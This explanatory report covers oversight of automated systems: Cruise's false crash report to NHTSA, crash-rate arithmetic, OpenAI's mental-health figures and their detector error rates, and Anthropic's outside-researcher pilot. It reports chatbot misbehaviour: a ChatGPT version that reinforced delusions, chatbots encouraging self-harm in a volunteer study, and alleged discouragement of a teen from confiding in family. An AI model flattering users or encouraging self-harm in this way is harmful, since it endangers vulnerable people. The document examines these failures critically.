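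A system that collects only crash reports will miss other dangers. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything, and its operator then has nothing to report under the order. NHTSA has to learn of such cases from complaints, the press or local officials. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. One planned rule would also identify measures for tracking safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

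### What Cruise told officials

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

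Most of what outsiders know about the next few hours comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The car's cameras had recorded the whole event. A 45-second video with nine camera views, one showing the dragging, was ready by 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

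During the night, Cruise's staff worked with a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Early news stories had left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi, and executives were determined to correct them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made a four-second version that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. A vice president asked for another version that ended when she landed in front of the Cruise car. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise showed either version to regulators, but journalists saw only a clip that ended just before the robotaxi hit her. By the morning of 3 October the company's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew before the day's meetings with officials.

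Officials learned different things on 3 October depending on their agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments watched the full video and, according to Cruise's employees, discussed the dragging. NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, had video calls with poor connections. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise didn't mention the dragging in either call, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". NHTSA received the full video within hours. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the recording, and a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV had seen.

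Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing under the Standing General Order. Prosecutors later said its report left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. So NHTSA had a video that showed the dragging and a written report that didn't mention it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

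| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA | Preliminary investigation |
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of the driverless permit |
| November 2023 | NHTSA (recall filed by Cruise) | Recall of 950 vehicles for a software change |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Fine of $1.5 million for incomplete reports |
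| November 2024 | U.S. Attorney's Office | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports the NHTSA fine. Cruise was criminally charged with providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted the offence and promised to cooperate and submit annual reports. Prosecutors gave the company credit for its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

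In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that conducted that internal investigation, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later Cruise admitted to a crime that requires intent. The admission does not strictly contradict the firm's conclusions, since the charge concerned one written report and the firm had reserved the right to revise them. But Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. An inquiry whose client is the company under investigation is not independent, even if it has unlimited access to the company's records.

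The three payments total about $2.1 million, less than one per cent of the fine GSK paid for omitting safety data on Avandia from its reports. The suspension, about eleven months before the NHTSA fine, surely hurt Cruise more than the payments did. Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in its home city, and it then halted operations everywhere for a time.

### Crashes without miles

Like FAERS, NHTSA's crash data lack a denominator. NHTSA refused to add mileage in 2026, saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism and was never designed for comparing technologies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to find a defect, since a handful of similar crashes may be enough to show one, but it is less convincing as a reason to omit data that would help show whether a company's cars are becoming safer as its fleet grows.

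The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, ran into this problem with the reports for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, which left 736. They estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported 159 of these to the police, including 89 with Waymo vehicles and 50 with Cruise vehicles. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

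Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles:

64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Dividing all 89 crashes by the driverless miles would overstate Waymo's rate, at 1.78, because some of those crashes happened on supervised trips, whose miles would not be counted.

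For Cruise there are 50 crashes and no matching mileage. In October 2023 the company said it had driven more than five million miles in total. Suppose first that the 50 crashes happened over 5 million miles, and then that they happened over 20 million, a number chosen only for illustration:

50 crashes ÷ 5 million miles = 10 crashes per million miles

50 crashes ÷ 20 million miles = 2.5 crashes per million miles

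The same 50 crashes can look alarming or reassuring, depending on which mileage is chosen. Cruise's cars crashed about two and a half times as often as human drivers using the first mileage, but 38 per cent less often using the second. Their crash rate would equal the human rate at about 12.3 million miles. Cruise's own figure doesn't resolve this, because it stops in October 2023 and IIHS's data run to the end of 2024.

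Waymo keeps its mileage up to date on a public website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

The method comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The human rates come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo,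 but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo lists the NHTSA report numbers of the crashes it counts, and anybody can compare them with the public database. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although it used an earlier period and its own method. Their results differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. They counted different kinds of crash and used different benchmarks, so neither figure refutes the other.

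The mileage is harder to check, and IIHS had to take it from Waymo. An error would have to be very large to matter in this case, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of 50 million. A partial check is also available in California, where Waymo has driven more than half of its driverless miles. The state's utilities commission receives data on rides and miles, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger. Waymo supplies these figures too, but a regulator requires it to. Since California can collect mileage, NHTSA presumably could as well.

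Some safety advocates still consider Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are rare. A total of three serious crashes is encouraging, but it is so small that the exact percentage could easily change, and the results may not carry over to snow or country roads. The more general problem is that Waymo publishes a favourable record by choice while its competitors publish nothing comparable. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale but said that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

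### What exposed the omission, and what chatbots lack

Cruise had the best evidence of what happened on 2 October, but others had some too. The crash took place on a busy street. Firefighters found the woman underneath the car and told the press. The police wrote a collision report and could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it in exchange for a copy of the 14-second clip, which did not show the dragging. They saw the full video the next day. Because several agencies had some of the evidence, Cruise could not control what they told one another.

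NHTSA relies on the same kind of outside evidence to find missing reports, checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints. The reporting duty gave prosecutors a specific false statement to act on, because Cruise had to put its account in writing. Claims Journal (2024) quotes Martha Boersch, a federal prosecutor, as saying that self-driving car companies "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators". The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without waiting for a court to decide whether anyone had meant to deceive it.

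A harmful conversation with a chatbot usually leaves no scene for anyone to attend. If a user later dies, the police report and death certificate may not mention the chatbot. A relative may find the conversation on the user's phone, and the police can seek the developer's records, but somebody has to suspect a connection first. Chatbots also need no permit. Legislators could require both permits and reports, but private conversations would still be less visible than a crash on Market Street.

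This makes the Standing General Order difficult to copy directly for chatbots. An airbag deployment is a clear-cut event, and the police, a hospital or a tow-truck driver may know about it independently of the manufacturer. A rule for chatbots would need a different trigger, perhaps a conversation in which the system detects a suicide plan. The developer would then design the detector, set its threshold and hold the conversations it missed. A regulator could compare the reports with police records only in the few cases that had come to outside attention. To find others, it would need access to a sample of the conversations the developer had not flagged.

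## OpenAI's figures on users in mental-health crisis

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, already searches its usage data for conversations that suggest a mental-health crisis. On 27 October 2025 it chose to publish estimates of how common they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, meaning attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. For each, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing such conversations and how ChatGPT should and shouldn't reply. It uses the guides to train its models and to measure how they behave.

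### From shares to people

OpenAI gave only percentages. At its developer conference that month, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that figure to convert two of the percentages into numbers of people. The last column of the table shows the same conversion using the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

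| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates of October 2025 still held eleven months later, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI also describes the 1.2 billion as its "collective" weekly users, which may include people who use only products other than ChatGPT. Its one substantial update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), came out in February, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. It announced new tests that simulate long conversations and a feature that would alert a person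 chosen by the user, but it gave no new rates.

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one kind of sign. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a typical person sends. The figures are weekly, so the total for a year could range from little more than 1.2 million people, if the same people appear every week, to more than fifty times that, if the group changes completely each week. OpenAI could presumably work out from its account records which is closer to the truth.

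### What the clinicians judged

More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network helped with this work. They wrote ideal replies, rated different models' replies and advised on the general approach. The improvements OpenAI reported are in an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, that it released on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI measured the improvements in three ways.

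| Area | Drop in substandard replies in real use, against the August GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, against the older GPT-4o | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard on hard test conversations, August GPT-5 and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

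All three measures agree, which is mildly reassuring, but they are less independent than they look. OpenAI set the standard for a good reply in each area, and its own software scored the hard tests. The clinicians, who compared more than 1,800 replies, provide the nearest thing to an outside check. However, they compared the update with a model two versions older, so their percentages are weak evidence about the change since August.

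Clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, which OpenAI calls fair. The significance of this figure depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If two clinicians each labelled half of all replies undesirable at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent would be a clear improvement. If each labelled only a fifth undesirable, they would agree by chance 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 71 per cent would be hardly any better. OpenAI did not publish how often clinicians labelled replies undesirable, so readers cannot calculate the agreement expected by chance. Some disagreement is to be expected, because psychiatrists also disagree about what to say to a suicidal patient.

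OpenAI does not give the starting rates for the reductions in real use. A fall of 65 per cent could mean that substandard replies went from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, which is a large difference for the million or so people in the suicide row. On the hard tests, 9 per cent of replies about suicide still fell short after the update. OpenAI chose the test conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

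The clinicians graded what ChatGPT wrote, so their work also does not test the 0.15 per cent figure. OpenAI does not report that anyone checked a sample of users to see whether its system had identified the right ones.

### Why the rate can't be checked without error rates

Take an invented population of one million weekly users, of whom 1,500, or 0.15 per cent, really are planning suicide. A detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

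1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 true cases flagged

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 other people flagged

1,350 + 9,985 = 11,335 people flagged in all

Only about 12 per cent of the people flagged are true cases. A company that published the share of users its detector flagged would report 1.13 per cent, more than seven times the real rate, even though the detector classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. The healthy group is so large that even a small error rate within it produces more false positives than there are true cases.

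The same arithmetic can be run backwards, from a published rate to the true one. If a detector flags a given number of people, then

true cases = (people flagged − false-alarm rate × population) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the detector flags 1,500 people in the million, a headline rate of 0.15 per cent. The table applies the formula to three invented detectors.

| True cases the detector finds | Other people it wrongly flags | True cases per million users | True cases among 800 million users |
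|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 556 | About 445,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,556 | About 1.2 million |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2,801 | About 2.2 million |

The same headline figure could therefore mean fewer than half a million people or more than two million, and all three detectors would seem to work very well in a product demonstration. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI explains that to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations it has to accept some false alarms, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also says in the post that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for such errors, but the post gives neither the error rates nor any method of correction, so a reader can't repeat the calculation.

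Clinicians could measure the false alarms fairly easily by reading a random sample of flagged conversations and counting how many were flagged wrongly. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the invented population, the detector misses 150 people among the 988,665 it does not flag, or about one in 6,600, so a reviewer who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find one or two. An outside auditor could reduce the work by concentrating on users who fell just short of being flagged, but would still have to read the private conversations of thousands of people with nothing wrong. OpenAI may not have the staff for this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

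Researchers without access to OpenAI's records have found other evidence, but none of it supplies a rate. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long use of chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. This doesn't contradict the 91 per cent that OpenAI reported for its hard tests, because people who volunteer their logs after being harmed will have worse logs than most, and they may have used older models. The study shows that such replies occur and how they develop over a long conversation, but 19 volunteers can't show how often they occur among 800 million people.

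Hospitals see patients whom OpenAI can no longer observe once they log off. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61 per cent of the cases researchers identified at one large medical centre were people in their first episode of psychosis. This figure can help psychiatrists decide whom to ask about chatbots, but it can't be used to calculate the risk per user because the hospital's data, like FAERS, don't include the total number of people exposed.

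A company can also invite outside researchers in, as OpenAI did with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthropic later did in a pilot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, describe OpenAI's joint work with MIT, which combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this comparison doesn't establish whether heavy use was the cause. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before. Its monitoring also may not have given the earliest warning of users' delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs was a run of puzzling emails to the company's leaders in March 2025, from people describing incredible conversations with the chatbot.

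### The dispute over what OpenAI publishes

Two weeks before the figures came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had dealt with ChatGPT's mental-health problems well enough to allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, replied in a *New York Times* essay (reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*) that the company should prove it. He accepted that the new figures were a small step but said they could not show improvement without earlier figures for comparison. He asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

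Adler's strongest evidence is an earlier failure. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and it later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Adler says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. If a company can skip a test that cheap, its general assurance that it has a problem under control is weak evidence that it does.

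OpenAI did compare its models' replies over time, so the complaint applies mainly to the shares of users in distress. The company says that its methods will keep changing and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Statisticians have long faced this problem, and they usually solve it by running the old and new methods on the same data for a while.

Other disputes concern research that OpenAI may have held back. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a *WIRED* report in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports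 that he described in a farewell message a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* notes that he then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions to the problems it finds as well as publish research on them. This gives managers a reason to delay any finding for which they have no solution yet, though it is a respectable view of a company's responsibilities.

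More staff left in 2026. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. It had also dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and warned that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts as they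 used to.

None of these people alleged that OpenAI had falsified the mental-health figures. Cunningham's complaint was about economics, and those of Robinson and the three researchers were about safety more broadly. Former employees can have grievances, and the *WIRED* sources were anonymous. OpenAI published the October post even though headlines about a million users in distress were predictable, which counts somewhat in its favour. But OpenAI, unlike GSK with its trial register, could choose what to publish and when, and it has not published such figures on a fixed schedule since.

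### What lawsuits have brought out

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to an account of the court filings by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. The group says the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. His parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

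The parents had found the conversations on their son's phone, so they could read what the chatbot had written without discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Other families may not have a copy. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and alleged that the company had refused to hand over the son's full chat history.

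Discovery can also reach company records that were never on anyone's phone, such as internal test results, detector thresholds and emails about whether to delay a launch. The public would learn far more about the 0.15 per cent from these than from any single transcript. But companies usually produce such documents under a confidentiality order, and a settlement can keep them out of public view permanently. The process is also slow. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. In late February 2026, six months after the Raines sued, a California court had just combined several of the mental-health cases into one proceeding and had not yet assigned a judge to coordinate it, according to OpenAI's update.

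In the same update, OpenAI said that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in a public court. It had filed Adam's transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. Discovery can also intrude on families' privacy, because each side can request information from the other. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial, which the family's lawyers called harassment. OpenAI maintains that it asks only for information relevant to the case.

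The largest release of conversations came from a dispute unrelated to mental health. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. Some users asked to intervene, and one called the order mass surveillance, but Wang denied their requests. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

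The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and OpenAI had offered 20 million. After the publishers accepted the smaller number, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to their work. It argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the rest were irrelevant to the case. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. In December she rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought that removing names, together with a protective order limiting who could see the logs, protected users well enough. But removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in it.

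That ruling came just over two years after the first complaint. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predates GPT-5 and the improvements OpenAI claimed for it. If 0.05 per cent of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, as in October 2025, the sample would contain about 10,000 such messages even with only one message per conversation, and real conversations are longer. The publishers' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the copyright case. A psychiatrist who wanted to test OpenAI's detector on them would have no right to see them.

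### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Under Section 6(b) of its founding statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can order companies to answer questions for a study, even if nobody has sued them and it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

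Of the compulsory routes, the FTC's orders come closest to addressing how well OpenAI's detectors work, because the agency can ask for the monitoring methods and put the same questions to seven companies. But the orders focus on minors, and most of the people in OpenAI's figures are probably adults. Anthropic was not among the recipients. The FTC asked mainly about company practices, so its orders intrude less on users' privacy than a demand for 20 million conversations. Commercial confidentiality is more likely to limit what the public learns, because the statute bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential business information, which could easily include a detector's error rates.

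What the FTC learns from a study may lead it to sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, but the study itself does not change any product. It may also take years. The agency sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

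## Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, let three outside teams use its usage data to study their own questions, although no court or regulator had ordered it to. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that researchers outside AI companies otherwise have to rely on the companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. The teams received categories and percentages from Anthropic Insights, a tool that the company introduced in 2024 under the name Clio, and never read Claude users' conversations.

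### From conversations to percentages

A researcher using the tool first writes a question to ask about every conversation in a sample, such as what task the user is working on. Anthropic calls such a question a facet. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. A model reads each conversation and answers the question, under instructions to leave out private details. If the question has fixed answers or a scale, the tool counts the answers. If the answers are open-ended, the tool converts each one into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the answers whose numbers are close together.

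The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a further automated check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. The researcher sees only titles, descriptions and counts.

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a single person, a firm of 15 or a village of 100. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They rely on several imperfect barriers in a row rather than a mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text.

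To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, on topics they had fixed beforehand. The tool put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is a good result on a fairly easy task, since real conversations wander more. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the tool assigns each of them to only one group. A more serious limit is that the 2024 tests covered only questions about a conversation's topic, and not the questions a safety regulator would most want to ask, about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic warns readers not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of results on those questions.

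### Who took part, and on what terms

Anthropic invited Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, the non-profit that Tom Cunningham joined after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic says it chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt.

The partnerships began in February 2026. Each research team wrote a proposal and a set of questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the questions into a form the tool could run, and the company's legal and privacy staff reviewed them. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own servers at its own expense. The research teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

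| Team | Sample | Subject | Open-ended categories altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33%, plus one entire question | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, a programming tool | Time that programmers save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

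All the conversations dated from April and May 2026 and came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out businesses on its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the connection that other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Tamkin and colleagues said in 2024 that they made a similar exclusion because they were studying individual use. The API exclusion limits safety research, because a companion app or a children's homework helper that runs on Claude would normally use the API, and its conversations could not have appeared in any of the three studies. METR's sample was narrower still because it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

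The contracts let Anthropic review the teams' work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They also allow the teams to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is probably the easiest ground to apply too broadly, since a company may sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is wrong. Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned descriptions of how the tool works.

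### What the teams found

Stanford's full results appeared in November 2026. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. They sorted the tasks into four levels by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. Personal notes are at the lowest level, a delicate client email is consequential, and a regulatory filing is high-stakes. They classed 44 per cent of tasks as consequential and 12 per cent as high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24 per cent were high-stakes.

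Anthropic's announcement presents this as more than half of Claude conversations. But 34 per cent of the conversations contained no task to classify, and the Stanford percentages leave those out:

(44% + 12%) × 66% = 37% of all conversations

That is still a lot of consequential work, and more than earlier research had suggested, but it is not more than half. The same correction applies to the figure for teaching. Claude taught the user something in 67 per cent of the conversations that Shao and colleagues assessed for teaching, or 47 per cent of the whole sample.

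The user led and Claude assisted in 72 per cent of conversations, while Claude did the work with little or no human input in about 18 per cent. People usually reworked Claude's output. They used it unchanged in 21 per cent of the most trivial tasks and 13 per cent of the high-stakes ones. But on high-stakes tasks they reworked it less often than on merely consequential ones (52 per cent against 60 per cent), and more often just asked Claude to explain. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken on the tasks where it matters most.

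They also looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, and found it in 49.7 per cent of conversations. They attributed 38.6 per cent of these cases to Claude, 19.4 per cent to the user and 42.0 per cent to both. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, accounted for 8.3 per cent of friction cases, or about 4 per cent of all conversations. This is the closest figure to a safety statistic, but it is probably a poor estimate. The labelling model was given only the conversation, so an invented court case that nobody noticed would most likely not count as friction. The breakdown also comes from open-ended categories, which Anthropic advises against using to measure how common a problem is.

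In the Oxford team's early results, users tended to show positive feelings when Claude was warm, pushback when it refused or disagreed, and intellectual engagement when its replies were eccentric. The relations between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These results don't establish whether the mood or the behaviour came first, because a cheerful user may well draw a warmer reply. The tool also used a model to label both sides of each conversation. If that model overrates both warmth and good mood in pleasant conversations, the two will rise together whatever the user felt.

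METR is estimating how much time coding tools save. METR (2026) had tried the idea out in February on a smaller set of Claude Code transcripts, using a measure that Anthropic had devised for its own study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

A job that would take three hours without AI and takes one hour with Claude scores 3. METR preliminarily found in the pilot that newer Claude models save considerably more time than older ones. Nobody observed how long the jobs would have taken without AI, so Claude estimated those times. METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two correlated.

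A correlation does not reveal a constant proportional error, however. If Claude guessed double the true time for every job, the correlation would be perfect, but every time savings factor would be double its true value. This error would not affect a comparison of two models, because the doubling cancels out, but it would inflate an estimate of the total hours saved.

METR's project overlapped with Anthropic's own research on Claude Code. Anthropic found that people make about 70 per cent of planning decisions but only 20 per cent of decisions on how to carry out the plan. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and says that both teams' work improved. That may well be true, though teams that compare notes are also more likely to share mistakes. In August METR and Oxford were still writing up their results, and Stanford's paper appears to be the only full report so far.

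### How independent the access was

The teams chose their own questions and could publish their findings, subject to the four grounds for review. They had much more trouble checking the method.

Because the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, no outside team could read one to check whether the tool had labelled it correctly. Anthropic's own researchers do not read the conversations either when they use the tool, but they can reword a question many times over several weeks and see how the answers change. Outside teams would have needed another privacy review for every new attempt on real data, and Anthropic judged that this would make the studies unworkable. The teams therefore practised on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which they could read.

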